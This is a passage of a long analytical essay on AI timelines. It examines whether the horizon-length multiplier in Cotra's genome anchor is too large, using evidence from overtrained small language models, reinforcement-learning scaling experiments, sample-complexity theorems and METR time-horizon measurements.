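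Shah's word "negligible" is also a demanding condition if the long stage consists of episodes as long as the genome anchor's. On the data-bound reading, about 1.7e9 of a brain-sized network's 7e14 data points are five-year episodes. If all the other data points were single tokens, they would add up to about 2.3e14 subjective seconds, and the long episodes would still add up to more than a thousand times as much. The two stages would use the same compute only if about 1.4 million long episodes were enough, so next-token prediction would have to replace more than 99.9% of the long episodes before the long stage stopped using most of the compute.

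### The argument from overtrained models

Neither Shah nor Kokotajlo had today's small language models in front of him. Those models seem to strengthen the short-horizon view, and the inference from them to the genome anchor goes like this:

1. A model with about 7.5e8 parameters could do transformative work if it trained on enough data points of the right kind.
2. Most of the genome anchor's 3e33 FLOP comes from the assumption that each data point lasts about five years.
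3. Developers already train models of this size on thousands of times as many data points as the anchor's median implies, and each of those data points is one token.
4. **Next-token prediction teaches the skills for which Cotra introduced the long horizon, or teaches enough of them that a little fine-tuning supplies the rest.**
5. Developers therefore don't need long data points in large numbers, and the effective horizon of the whole run is close to one token.
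6. The multiplier is too large by many orders of magnitude.

Step 1 is the compact-architecture reading of the anchor, step 2 is arithmetic, and step 3 follows from published token counts. The argument depends on step 4. The surplus of tokens in step 3 doesn't make step 4 more likely. It shows that developers have plenty of short data points, but not what the model learned from them.

The main skill in question is learning itself. Gradient descent needs far more experience than a person does. By Cotra's count, DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of the strategy game StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. She doubted that anyone would soon write an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, so she expected developers to rely on meta-learning, which means using gradient descent to find a model that can learn new skills quickly. If each training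 episode consists of mastering a skill that takes a person months, the episode lasts months. Step 4 is the claim that a model can acquire this ability to learn quickly by predicting text.

There is some evidence that short-horizon training can produce a model that learns new tasks, at least over short periods. GPT-3 could work out what a user wanted from two or three examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it on long episodes. Cotra gave this little weight because a person who speaks English and French would immediately understand the point of two translated sentences, so the model had learned something that takes people less than a minute. At the time, Kokotajlo gave about a 25% chance that a pretrained model that did very well on all the usual language tests would have done so by developing general intelligence, and Shah gave 10 to 20%.

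Larger models have since provided better evidence. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, reports that models' task time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute, which implies that the fast growth happened while that share was still small. This fits Shah's view that the later stage of training needs little compute after a great deal of next-token prediction. The predicted slowdown fits that view less well, because it suggests that longer tasks require a lot of compute once the early gains run out.

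This evidence comes from models much larger than 7.5e8 parameters, so anyone who uses it to defend step 4 has given up step 1 and adopted the data-bound reading, in which the token counts of small models don't matter.

### Cotra's revisions in 2022 and after

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% in 2020 to 35%, and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Some of her reasons concerned the horizon.

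In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost anything a remote worker can, including mastering a difficult new skill from scratch. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning research, because that would speed up everything else. Coding suits short-horizon training because there is a lot of code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas much of the thought behind a biology experiment never gets into the paper. Models that learn inefficiently and stay close to their training data might therefore transform AI research before anyone builds a model that learns as quickly as a person.

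She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Her original short-horizon range was centered on 32 seconds. The new anchor still allows for reinforcement learning after pretraining, as long as it takes many orders of magnitude less data.

Cotra had changed her mind about whether the first transformative models would need meta-learning over long periods. She was not conceding that the multiplier was too large, and said she had seen little evidence in those two years that such meta-learning took less compute than she had thought. Her change of mind matters a lot for the genome anchor, because a developer who doesn't need the ability that evolution selected for has no reason to use that anchor, whatever its horizon.

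In the comments under *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader argued that the Chinchilla result made models much smaller than a brain look more promising. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in more per second, so evolution may have built bigger brains than it would have needed with unlimited data. Another commenter agreed that a smaller model can reach the same capabilities for about the same compute if it trains for longer, but replied that the larger model learns faster from the same new data and is more intelligent in the sense that matters. If that is right, overtraining can give a small model more skills without making it learn as fast as step 4 requires.

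Cotra returned to transfer in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan thinks AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. Cotra asked him how plausible it was that skills would transfer from areas where data is easy to collect, for instance if meta-learning became very effective with most of the training on games, code and simulations. She was asking whether such data could supply the meta-learning that she had treated in 2020 as the most likely reason for a long horizon.

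She gives her 2026 position in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after joining METR. In January she had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks. In February, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a bug in its modelling and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them on every attempt. METR had timed people on only five of the 19.

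The post's argument about long projects matters more for the genome anchor. Cotra argues that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Debugging a failing test is hard to divide up because each action depends on the one before, but a month of work usually divides into parts, and most software projects of many months seem to her to be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may be an exception. If she is right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

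Cotra was writing about what finished models can do and didn't apply the point to training. If it does apply there, and no training episode has to be longer than 80 hours, the genome anchor's median falls from 3e33 to about 5e30 FLOP. With episodes of two working months, the median is about 2e31. Both are still four to six orders of magnitude above the estimate with one-second data points. The long projects in her post are jobs for agents that already know how to program, and dividing up a job doesn't explain how a model would learn an unfamiliar one.

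### What the 2026 retrospective implies for the horizon

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the whole forecast in 2026 and attributed most of its error to algorithmic progress. By his figures, Cotra's assumptions made effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. He cites a recalculation of a later model that Tom Davidson built on Cotra's. The recalculation corrects the growth rates without changing the horizon, and gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI. So the forecast being about twenty years too late is poor evidence that Cotra's horizons were too long.

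Alexander doesn't think the horizons were right either. He rules out seconds, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and he considers years unlikely, because most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. He cites the AI Futures team's guess that AI would begin seriously improving itself at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. But he finds that the errors cancel out, because the forecast hardly changes if he keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

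Part of this argument depends on treating METR's measure as if it were Cotra's. The two are related, and AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of horizons back to her 2020 definition. But her short-horizon hypothesis is about the length of training examples, so a model that learned mostly from one-token data points and can do a task that takes hours is evidence for it. Alexander's observation does count against a different claim, that a model limited to tasks of a few seconds would be transformative.

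He also says that the differences between horizons hardly matter when the forecast spans about twelve orders of magnitude. They do matter for the genome anchor, because going from one second to five years accounts for about eight orders of magnitude. His argument is stronger for dates, though, because an overly long horizon delays the forecast less when effective compute grows faster. A factor of 1.7e8 takes about 15 years to make up at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about eight years at 10.7-fold.

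Cotra treated the horizon and algorithmic progress as separate terms, but in practice they overlap. Algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and a better reward model or a way of dividing long tasks into short ones would reduce that computation. If researchers have been finding such methods, part of what Alexander counts as faster algorithms may be a shorter horizon. How much would depend on the tasks behind the growth figures, and figures that measured only next-token prediction would include none of it.

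## The view that overtrained language models do not test the multiplier

Someone could accept all of these token counts and still think that they have no bearing on the genome anchor. Cotra introduced the long horizon because she thought that a transformative model would have to learn new things about as quickly as a person does, and that developers might need years of subjective time to see whether a change to the model had improved that ability. She did not introduce it because she expected data to be scarce. If she was right, even a trillion extra tokens would not supply the kind of examples that the model needs.

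### From efficient learning to a horizon of years

Cotra started from what a single model would have to do to transform the world economy. By her standard, the economy had to grow ten times faster than the prevailing rate, which for a model trained in 2020 meant doubling by about 2024. A model might achieve this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by speeding up research on some other transformative technology by much more than ten times. Both would repeatedly confront it with things its training data didn't cover. An automated worker has to learn new skills on the job, and an automated scientist has to make sense of a complex field with little help from human researchers, who would be too slow to keep up.

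Gradient descent is much too inefficient for that, so Cotra expected developers to need meta-learning. She suggests that people do better because they can reason about what a piece of information means and revise their beliefs selectively, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, applies the same update rule to every data point. Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient, so she thought it unlikely that a hand-written rule would make meta-learning unnecessary.

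The horizon depends on how long it takes to judge such a model. Evolution is the only process known to have produced efficient learners. Mice, crows and dogs can learn skills their ancestors never needed, and a dog can learn over several months to guide a blind person or herd sheep. Cotra infers that natural selection shaped brains for learning over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years. A slight difference in how well two animals learn affects their survival and offspring only after they have had time to learn something useful. She concludes that it could take about a generation of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better.

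She takes only the length of one trial from natural selection, and calls it a "naive" default that could turn out to be much too long. This is a weaker claim than the evolution anchor, which assumes that training would repeat all the computation of natural selection.

The last step is the weakest. Evolution took a generation to select between learners because survival and reproduction were its only signals, but that doesn't mean every test of a learner must take that long. A music teacher can often tell after a few lessons which of two pupils learns faster, but not which will remember the material next year, organise what they know, or keep practising. The argument is more convincing if it applies only to the parts of learning that take a long time to show.

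Cotra also describes two ways a developer could train for this ability. In the first, several copies of an agent would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for subjective years at a time, and training would reward them for how well they did over the whole episode. In the second, a model would work on ordinary tasks, such as writing code, but get feedback at much longer intervals. The developer would have to run the model thousands of times faster than a person thinks, so that a few subjective years took a few hours.

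Even at that speed, 10,000 successive updates would take nearly six years if each episode takes five hours. Running many episodes at once gives a better signal for each update but doesn't shorten the total time.

### What more tokens can and cannot teach

Suppose a small change to a language model would make it better at learning a trade over three months and have no other effect. The change would not improve the model's predictions of web text, because no passage requires the model to learn anything for three months. Gradient descent would therefore not push the model toward the change, however many tokens the developer trained it on.

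Next-token prediction does reward learning over shorter stretches. A model that makes good use of the first half of a document will predict the second half better, and this is probably how GPT-3 came to work out tasks from examples in its prompt. But the reward can't extend beyond the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Shah pointed this out in a discussion with Kokotajlo of Cotra's draft, and took GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens as the maximum horizon of any task GPT-3 does.

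The table converts several context windows into subjective time at three tokens per second. The last column compares each window with the genome anchor's median data point of 1.7e8 seconds, or about 5e8 tokens.

| Window | Tokens | Subjective time | Times shorter than the median data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2,048 | 11 minutes | 250,000 |
| Qwen3, first two stages of pretraining | 4,096 | 23 minutes | 125,000 |
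| Qwen3, last stage | 32,768 | 3 hours | 15,000 |
| One million tokens | 1,000,000 | 3.9 days | 500 |

Some current models accept about a million tokens, but most of their training may have used much shorter sequences. Few documents would fill such a window. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or 12 hours of reading. If the developer fills the rest of the window with unrelated documents, remembering the first one doesn't help the model predict the last.

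Shah also used the window to count examples. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens make up about 150 million windows, which he rounded to 100 million "effective examples". He thought Cotra's framework was consistent with GPT-3 doing well on some tasks with horizons of thousands of tokens.

Counted this way, GPT-3 had fewer than one window per thousand parameters. Qwen3-0.6B read about 35 trillion tokens in windows of 4,096, which is 8.5 billion windows, or 14 per parameter. That is within the anchor's range of 2.3 to 28 data points per parameter, so Qwen3-0.6B had about enough examples for a horizon of 23 minutes. This estimate is generous, because only the part of its training that depended on the whole window would count. Further tokens would add more windows of the same length. Training on 1.7 billion windows of a million tokens each would have required nearly 50 times as much text, and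 each window would still have been 500 times too short.

More tokens could even reduce a model's incentive to learn during an episode, as Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He imagines training a model to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. The model can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology. The more it knows at the start, the less it gains by learning. He thinks this problem didn't arise in evolution because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge of the world, so people have to learn it.

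A language model with under a billion parameters is in a somewhat similar position, since it can't memorise trillions of tokens. That might push it to learn from its context more than a larger model trained on the same text would. But it can store what it learns only in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing text, and these are lost when the text leaves the window. A commenter on Byrnes's post saw no reason why future models couldn't change their own weights as they work, as brains do. The window would then no longer limit how long they could learn, but developers would still have to train them to learn well this way.

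AI Futures Project describes current training in similar terms. It guesses that perhaps 90% is next-token prediction, 9% is simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% is everything else, whereas people also practise on tasks that take months or years and inherit the results of evolution. As an example of training that developers can't do, it says a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours. At three tokens per second, that is about 110 trillion tokens, only three times the number Qwen3-0.6B was trained on, so the amount of experience is not the main obstacle. A better reason, which the group also gives, is that a billion video games don't exist.

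### The size of the hard core

On the data-bound reading, the genome limits how many long examples a large network needs. Cotra calls the part of a model's abilities that requires them a "hard core" of long-horizon behaviour. In the general version of this view, some fraction p of the training data has to be long, and the average horizon of the whole run is at least

$$H \ge p \times H_{\text{long}}$$

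Cotra suggests 1% or 10% as possible values of p. With five-year episodes, these give average horizons of at least 20 days and about six months.

The genome anchor's fraction is much smaller, about one in 400,000, which makes the average horizon only about seven minutes, within the range she used for her short-horizon hypothesis. A successful training run with an average horizon of a few minutes would not refute this reading of the genome anchor, because a tiny share of five-year episodes would still account for most of the compute. Next-token prediction alone has an average horizon of a third of a second, about 1,300 times shorter than the genome anchor's.

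Studies of overtraining measure how a model's predictions improve as it is trained on more text, so they can help to estimate how much compute the short examples need. The size of the core is the number of long episodes that a large network needs on top of the text. We can't infer that number from the performance of a small model that has had no long episodes.

### Whether the genome is like a set of trained weights

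Some people who doubt that small language models test the genome anchor also doubt the anchor itself. Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), said in the online discussion of Cotra's draft that he couldn't see the anchor's merit. He thought it would make sense if people learned nothing during their lives, since everything an adult brain can do would then have to be in the genome.

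He proposed matching the two processes differently:

| In biology | In the genome anchor | In Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Trained parameters | Architecture, learning algorithm and hyperparameters |
| One lifetime, about a billion seconds | One training episode | One whole training run |
| Synapses of a particular adult | Perhaps the model's internal state during an episode | Trained parameters |
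| Many lifetimes | One training run | Several runs with different hyperparameters |

Hyperparameters are settings a programmer chooses before training, such as the number of layers. In his 2021 post, Byrnes compares the genome to the code a programmer writes to train a game-playing agent, and a lifetime of learning to the training.

He supports this by comparing the genome, which takes up less than a gigabyte and could encode knowledge in only part of that, with the neocortex, which has over 100 trillion synapses. He concludes that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. He later added that nobody knows how much information those synapses hold, since a perfectly regular grid of connections would hold none, but he thinks his conclusion holds even under very conservative assumptions. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* likewise puts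 the genome's capacity at a small fraction of the information in the brain's connections.

If Byrnes is right, a language model's parameters correspond most closely to the synapses of an adult brain. The brain has well over 100,000 times as many synapses as Qwen3-0.6B has parameters, and the near match between the model's parameter count and the size of the genome would be a coincidence. The genome would correspond to the training code and the settings Alibaba chose.

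Byrnes considered whether the anchor could be defended by interpreting the model as a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Its weights would correspond to the genome and its state to the synapses. He objected that such networks usually have more weights than state, whereas this one would need vastly more state than weights. This also shows why the compact-architecture reading requires such an unusual design.

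The objection weakens the genome anchor more than the small language models do. If one lifetime corresponds to one training run, developers need only enough runs to find good settings, not billions of five-year episodes. Byrnes guessed, with no particular basis, that 10 to 100 runs would be enough. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 1e28 FLOP, so that many runs would take 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude below the genome anchor. She was quite sceptical of the lifetime anchor, partly because models were already trained on far more data than a person sees, and doubts about it also apply to this estimate.

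Byrnes and Cotra mainly disagree about whether people or an automated search will design an efficient learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks automated search is good at producing algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and, he argues, work on fairly simple principles, and people designed all the well-known ones. He also thinks a search over episodes lasting weeks or months of real time would get too little feedback to design a learning algorithm from scratch. Cotra's plan to speed up the model partly answers this, but her only reason to think people won't find something better by hand is that progress on SGD has been slow for decades.

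Byrnes thinks the truth lies between the two analogies, much closer to his own. But his analogy doesn't explain why the genome, at 750 megabytes, is so much larger than the code that trains a language model. Either most of the genome has nothing to do with how people learn, or brains learn in a more intricate way than his "simple principles" suggest.

### What the view has to predict

Nobody has tested the long-horizon requirement either, so one could object that there is no more reason to believe in it than in a short one. This objection is largely fair, because the only support here for a figure of five years is the analogy with evolution. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length is too hard to measure to be useful for estimating training compute. It leans towards shorter horizons because researchers have so often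 turned long problems into short ones.

But the reply doesn't make small language models evidence for either side, because both sides would expect a model with 0.6 billion parameters to be poor at learning a new job. Neither side therefore has a new reason to change the weight it gave the genome anchor before such models existed, whether that was 10% or less.

People who hold this view risk dismissing every success of short-horizon training as irrelevant. Some successes are irrelevant, because the view concerns whether a model can work for weeks or months at something its training didn't cover and become good at it. In 2020 Cotra already expected models with short horizons to automate or speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service, routine coding and much of what a personal assistant does. A model can also finish a long software project by using skills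 it learned from text.

To test this view, a developer could train several copies of one model on different amounts of text, from 20 tokens per parameter up to tens of thousands. Each copy would then spend weeks of subjective time on an unfamiliar skill, using notes or further training to retain what it learns beyond its context window. If the view is right, the copies trained on more text would start out better but improve no faster once the task outgrows the window. Lengthening the training episodes, with the same total experience, would also make the model improve faster. If extra text alone speeds up learning over weeks, that would be strong evidence against the view.

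They also have to say where transfer from short tasks stops. Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training, in Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, and web navigation. Those tasks are far shorter than a month's work, so learning a job could still require a long horizon. But the finding does rule out the claim that training on short tasks never helps with longer ones.

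The data-bound reading's figure of 1.7 billion five-year episodes is also a prediction. If a brain-sized network already trained on text needed only a million such episodes to learn over months as well as a person does, the whole run would take about 4e30 FLOP, and the anchor's estimate would be nearly a thousand times too high. Stronger evidence against the view would be a model that had never trained on an episode longer than a few days but kept improving at an unfamiliar job for months, as fast as a person does.

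## Does the data requirement grow in proportion to the horizon?

In Cotra's formula, the experience a model needs grows in proportion to the horizon. The genome anchor applies this rule across eight orders of magnitude, but the most direct test of it covers a little over two.

The data requirement is proportional to Cotra's effective horizon length, H, by definition. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) describes H as a quantity that scales linearly with the data requirement and includes the delay before feedback, the rarity of rewards and the noise in them. But when Cotra puts a number on H, she claims that it is about as long as an episode or a generation, and that could be wrong. The question is whether a task with episodes a thousand times longer has an H a thousand times larger.

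### Why a longer horizon makes learning noisier

Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, have the model try actions, add up the rewards that follow each one, and adjust the parameters to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. If the sum covers a hundred steps, it mixes the effect of the first action with the effects of 99 later ones and with luck. If those contributions are independent, their variances add up, so the variance of the estimated gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Twice as many steps then require about twice as many samples for an equally precise estimate.

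*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* attributes the proportional growth in samples needed for longer reinforcement learning tasks to feedback that arrives late and bears on many earlier actions. Next-token prediction avoids this problem because the correct token arrives immediately and bears only on the prediction the model has just made.

### A toy task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents of many sizes on three games from the Procgen benchmark, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and an artificial task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training, so the researchers replaced each score with the least compute any model in the family needs to reach it. Measured this way, the results followed the same kind of power law that Kaplan's team had found for language models.

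The MNIST task isolates the horizon. At each step the agent sees a random digit and gets a reward of 1 if it labels the digit correctly. Nothing it does affects later digits, so the true horizon is one step. The researchers then made the algorithm behave as if it were longer. They credited each label with the rewards for the labels that came after it, discounted by

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

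and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1 the discount factor is zero and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256 it is about 0.992. (This h is about twice the discount horizon 1/(1 − γ).) Each run lasted about 34 million digits.

For a simplified version of the algorithm, they derived the covariance of the policy gradient as approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

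where neither Σ nor Π depends on h. Σ is the noise that the task has anyway, and Π is the noise from crediting an action with rewards it didn't cause. The bracket is zero when h = 1 and close to h − 2 when h is large. The number of samples should therefore be a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon.

The experimental results mostly matched the prediction. The number of digits an agent needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a linear function of h with a nonzero intercept. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the requirement fell as h rose, which the researchers suspect was due to a problem with their training settings.

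If each extra step of credit adds 1% as much noise as the task already has (a noise ratio r of 0.01), a horizon of 100 steps takes about twice as many samples as a horizon of one. A horizon of 256 steps takes about 3.5 times as many, and one of 10,000 steps takes about 101 times as many. At that length the task's own noise hardly matters, and each further doubling of the horizon roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

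The same arithmetic can be carried to the genome anchor, if one keeps its 1.7e9 data points and treats a five-year episode as 5e8 steps of one token each:

| Noise added per step of credit (r) | Multiplier on one-token training | Equivalent value of H | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5e8 | 5 years | 3e33 |
| 1e-3 | 5e5 | 2 days | 3e30 |
| 1e-6 | 500 | 3 minutes | 3e27 |
| 1e-9 | 1.5 | half a second | 9e24 |

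The additive form therefore multiplies the anchor's estimate by about r, and the multiplier disappears only if r is below roughly two in a billion. Nobody has measured r for a realistic task. The extrapolation also runs from 256 steps to 500 million, so the table is more useful for showing how much the estimate depends on r than for choosing a value for the multiplier.

The toy task may make long horizons look too easy, because its rewards come at every step and the longer horizon only blurs them. In a five-year episode with a single result at the end, the agent may also have to stumble on the right behaviour before it gets any useful feedback. Hilton and colleagues did not study rare or noisy rewards, which they warn could change the scaling law's exponent as well as its multiplier. They also caution that it is unclear whether the constant term ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

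The Dota 2 runs give a rough idea of how large the multiplier can be in a real game. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST with h = 1 to be compute-efficient. For comparison, an earlier study of generative modelling found a factor of about 20 between small images and text. The researchers think horizon length plausibly explains much of the gap between environments, but Dota 2 also differs from labelling digits in nearly every other way.

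Except on MNIST, the best model size for a given amount of compute was consistently smaller in their reinforcement learning tasks than in generative modelling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. So for a long horizon, one would expect a small model trained on an enormous amount of experience. Qwen3-0.6B fits that description, but only because Alibaba chose to overtrain it.

### What the theorems count

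Theorists have asked a similar question about simple environments. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an algorithm needs must grow with episode length, probably in proportion to it. Every known guarantee at the time had that property. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the length. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) removed the logarithm as well.

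Both results concern an agent in a world with a fixed, finite number of states and actions, which it explores in episodes of H steps. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 over an episode, because otherwise longer episodes would offer more reward and the comparison would be unfair. The whole reward can still come in the last step, so the theorems cover the rare rewards that the MNIST experiment left out. The algorithm must find a way of acting whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

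It can do so in few episodes because a long episode in an environment with few states revisits the same states many times. Each visit adds an observation of what an action does there. Wang and colleagues reuse these observations to simulate how other ways of acting would turn out, and return to the real environment only when the simulation would probably run out of data.

Despite the title of their paper, the theorems support Cotra's proportional law, because they count episodes, and an episode of H steps contains H steps of experience. Cotra likewise assumes a fixed number of episodes, each requiring more compute as it gets longer. Li and colleagues also note that any algorithm needs on the order of H steps. The conjecture they refuted would have made experience grow with the square of the horizon, so going from one second to five years would have multiplied the requirement by about 3e16.

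I would not put much weight on that support for anything like the genome anchor, though, because the assumptions are so restrictive.

These theorems are useful only for small worlds. With ten states and two actions, the bound of Li and colleagues contains a factor of 20 raised to some multiple of ten, which is about ten trillion if the multiple is one. They also assume that an episode is long compared with the number of states, so that states recur. Somebody learning a trade almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. Neural networks handle this by treating similar situations alike, an ability the theorems leave out. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues also has to compare an astronomically large set of possible policies, so it needs less experience only by using more computation, which is what the genome anchor estimates.

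### Longer tasks in practice

Recent experiments suggest that assuming proportional growth can be too optimistic. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new, on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many of them levelled off well below the best possible performance. Further experiments pointed to the long horizon as the main cause, and methods that shortened it helped a great deal. If the data requirement had grown only in proportion to the horizon, the algorithms that levelled off would have succeeded with enough data.

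Shortening the horizon can also hide information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent trained only on fixed-length segments may be unable to tell the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data and in simple environments without randomness. For example, a player might pick one of two keys at the start of a game and reach a locked door a thousand steps later. A hundred-step segment that includes the choice ends long before the door, so the choice seems to make no difference. The proof shows that shortening can fail, which is consistent with the 2025 experiments showing that it often works. How often useful skills depend on choices like this is an open question.

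When an agent has to find rewards by exploring, the data requirement can grow exponentially with the horizon. The online essay *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* describes a standard toy problem in which an agent must move n steps along a line before it gets any reward. If it picks left or right at random, it makes 20 correct moves in a row about once in a million attempts, and 30 about once in a billion. A record of one expert walking the line might remove nearly all of the difficulty, so this result applies to agents that start with no knowledge.

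The essay also gives cases where longer tasks are easier. A chess grandmaster may lose a game played in seconds that he would win with hours to think, since more time gives more chances to correct mistakes and build small advantages. A manager who hires badly can fire the person and try again. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, trained with a horizon of about a minute, learned to have its whole team fight a dangerous monster for an item that might pay off 20 or 30 minutes later. Perhaps it learned to recognise holding the item as a strong position, so that the credit arrived long before the item was used. The essay ultimately casts doubt on even a meaningful correlation between a task's length and how badly AI does on it.

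### Mixed horizons as rival laws

Nobody would train a model on five-year episodes alone. Cotra's example of an agent that learns to walk and then learns to walk left has N examples of one step and M examples of h steps, so its total experience is

$$D = N + M h$$

This is the same linear relationship that Hilton and colleagues found, with N as the constant and M as the slope, although their slope comes from noise and hers from a separate set of long examples. In both cases, a long horizon adds substantially to the training requirement only if M is large.

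Her other ways of averaging a mixture, the fixed share of long examples and the decay governed by q, also imply how experience grows with the horizon. The table compares them when the longest examples last a billion seconds, or 32 years.

| Mixture | Average horizon | Growth in experience when the longest horizon grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Every data point is long | 32 years | 10 times |
| 1% are long, the rest negligible | 116 days | 10 times |
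| Equal numbers at each of ten timescales | 3.5 years | 9 times |
| Decay with q = 0.2 | 4.4 years | 8 times |
| Decay with q = 0.8 | 15 minutes | 2 times |

With a fixed share of long examples, the experience required still grows in proportion to the horizon, but from a lower starting point. With q = 0.8, it grows much more slowly, roughly as the 0.3 power of the horizon. Cotra has no data for choosing q. She also doubts whether one can divide a trained agent's capacity by timescale at all, because it is very hard to see which part of a network serves which skill.

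The data-bound reading of the genome anchor is a mixture too, with M equal to 1.7e9 episodes of 1.7e8 seconds. Its average horizon depends on how many short examples go with them:

| One-token examples | Average horizon | Share of compute spent on the long episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3e14, or one per parameter | 16 minutes | over 99% |
| 7e14, from K = 1700 and α = 0.8 | 7 minutes | over 99% |
| 6e15, or 20 per parameter | 48 seconds | over 99% |

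The average example length falls twentyfold down the table, while training compute stays at about 3e33 FLOP. With 3e14 short examples, the 1.7e9 long ones would take less than half of the compute only if each lasted under 16 hours. With 6e15 short examples, that limit would rise to about two weeks.

So the additive form also gives no discount on the data-bound reading. The discount in the earlier table came from replacing part of a long-horizon requirement with a constant, which suits the compact-architecture reading. On the data-bound reading, the constant is the text. The 1.7e9 figure already excludes the text, because it covers only what has to be long.

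### Whether anyone can measure the horizon

A reader of Cotra's draft complained that her definition mixes units. She defines the effective horizon length as an amount of data, states it in subjective seconds, and uses it in the formula as subjective seconds per data point. This is easy to fix for text, because one subjective second is defined as three tokens, but harder for video, because the amount of data a person takes in each second depends on what one counts as data.

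A deeper problem is that the definition, taken literally, makes the horizon thousands of episodes long, because that is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change helped. If a change raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 51%, the difference is only about as large as its standard error even after 5,000 episodes with each version. The same is true when the unit is a single token. The formula works only if H is the length of one repetition and K covers the repetitions, which is how Cotra uses it.

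Another critic argued online that if horizon length mattered, it would already help predict how much compute ordinary training runs need. He thought the idea came down to either rare rewards or meta-learning. Brains and networks get around rare rewards by learning from constant prediction, he said, and developers can skip meta-learning if it increases the compute needed for training. His opponent replied that the absence of a result from the literature proves little. The claim about skipping meta-learning also does not address Cotra's 2020 argument that a transformative model would need it.

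Pablo Villalobos, the Epoch researcher who wrote *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, has a more practical objection, which is that the multiplier is hard to estimate. He sees two ways to do it. A laboratory can fit scaling laws to the task it cares about, but that takes the right training method and a lot of careful tuning, and even OpenAI got some of those measurements wrong. He thinks only a handful of organisations could do it, and only for training methods that already exist. The other way is to reason from the length of the task's feedback loops. A naive estimate of this kind is probably too high, since someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback within days. Nobody knows how to split such a task into its shorter parts or how much each part matters.

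One reader took Villalobos to mean that the problem was the exponent α, and calculated that if α could be anything from 0.3 to 1.6, the compute requirement would be uncertain by about 15 orders of magnitude. Villalobos replied that he thought α = 1 was more likely than not, but that the multiplier would be hard to estimate even then. The multiplier is the bigger problem for the genome anchor. Developers have trained many models with about 7.5e8 parameters, so uncertainty about the exponent matters little, but no training run has come near a five-year horizon.

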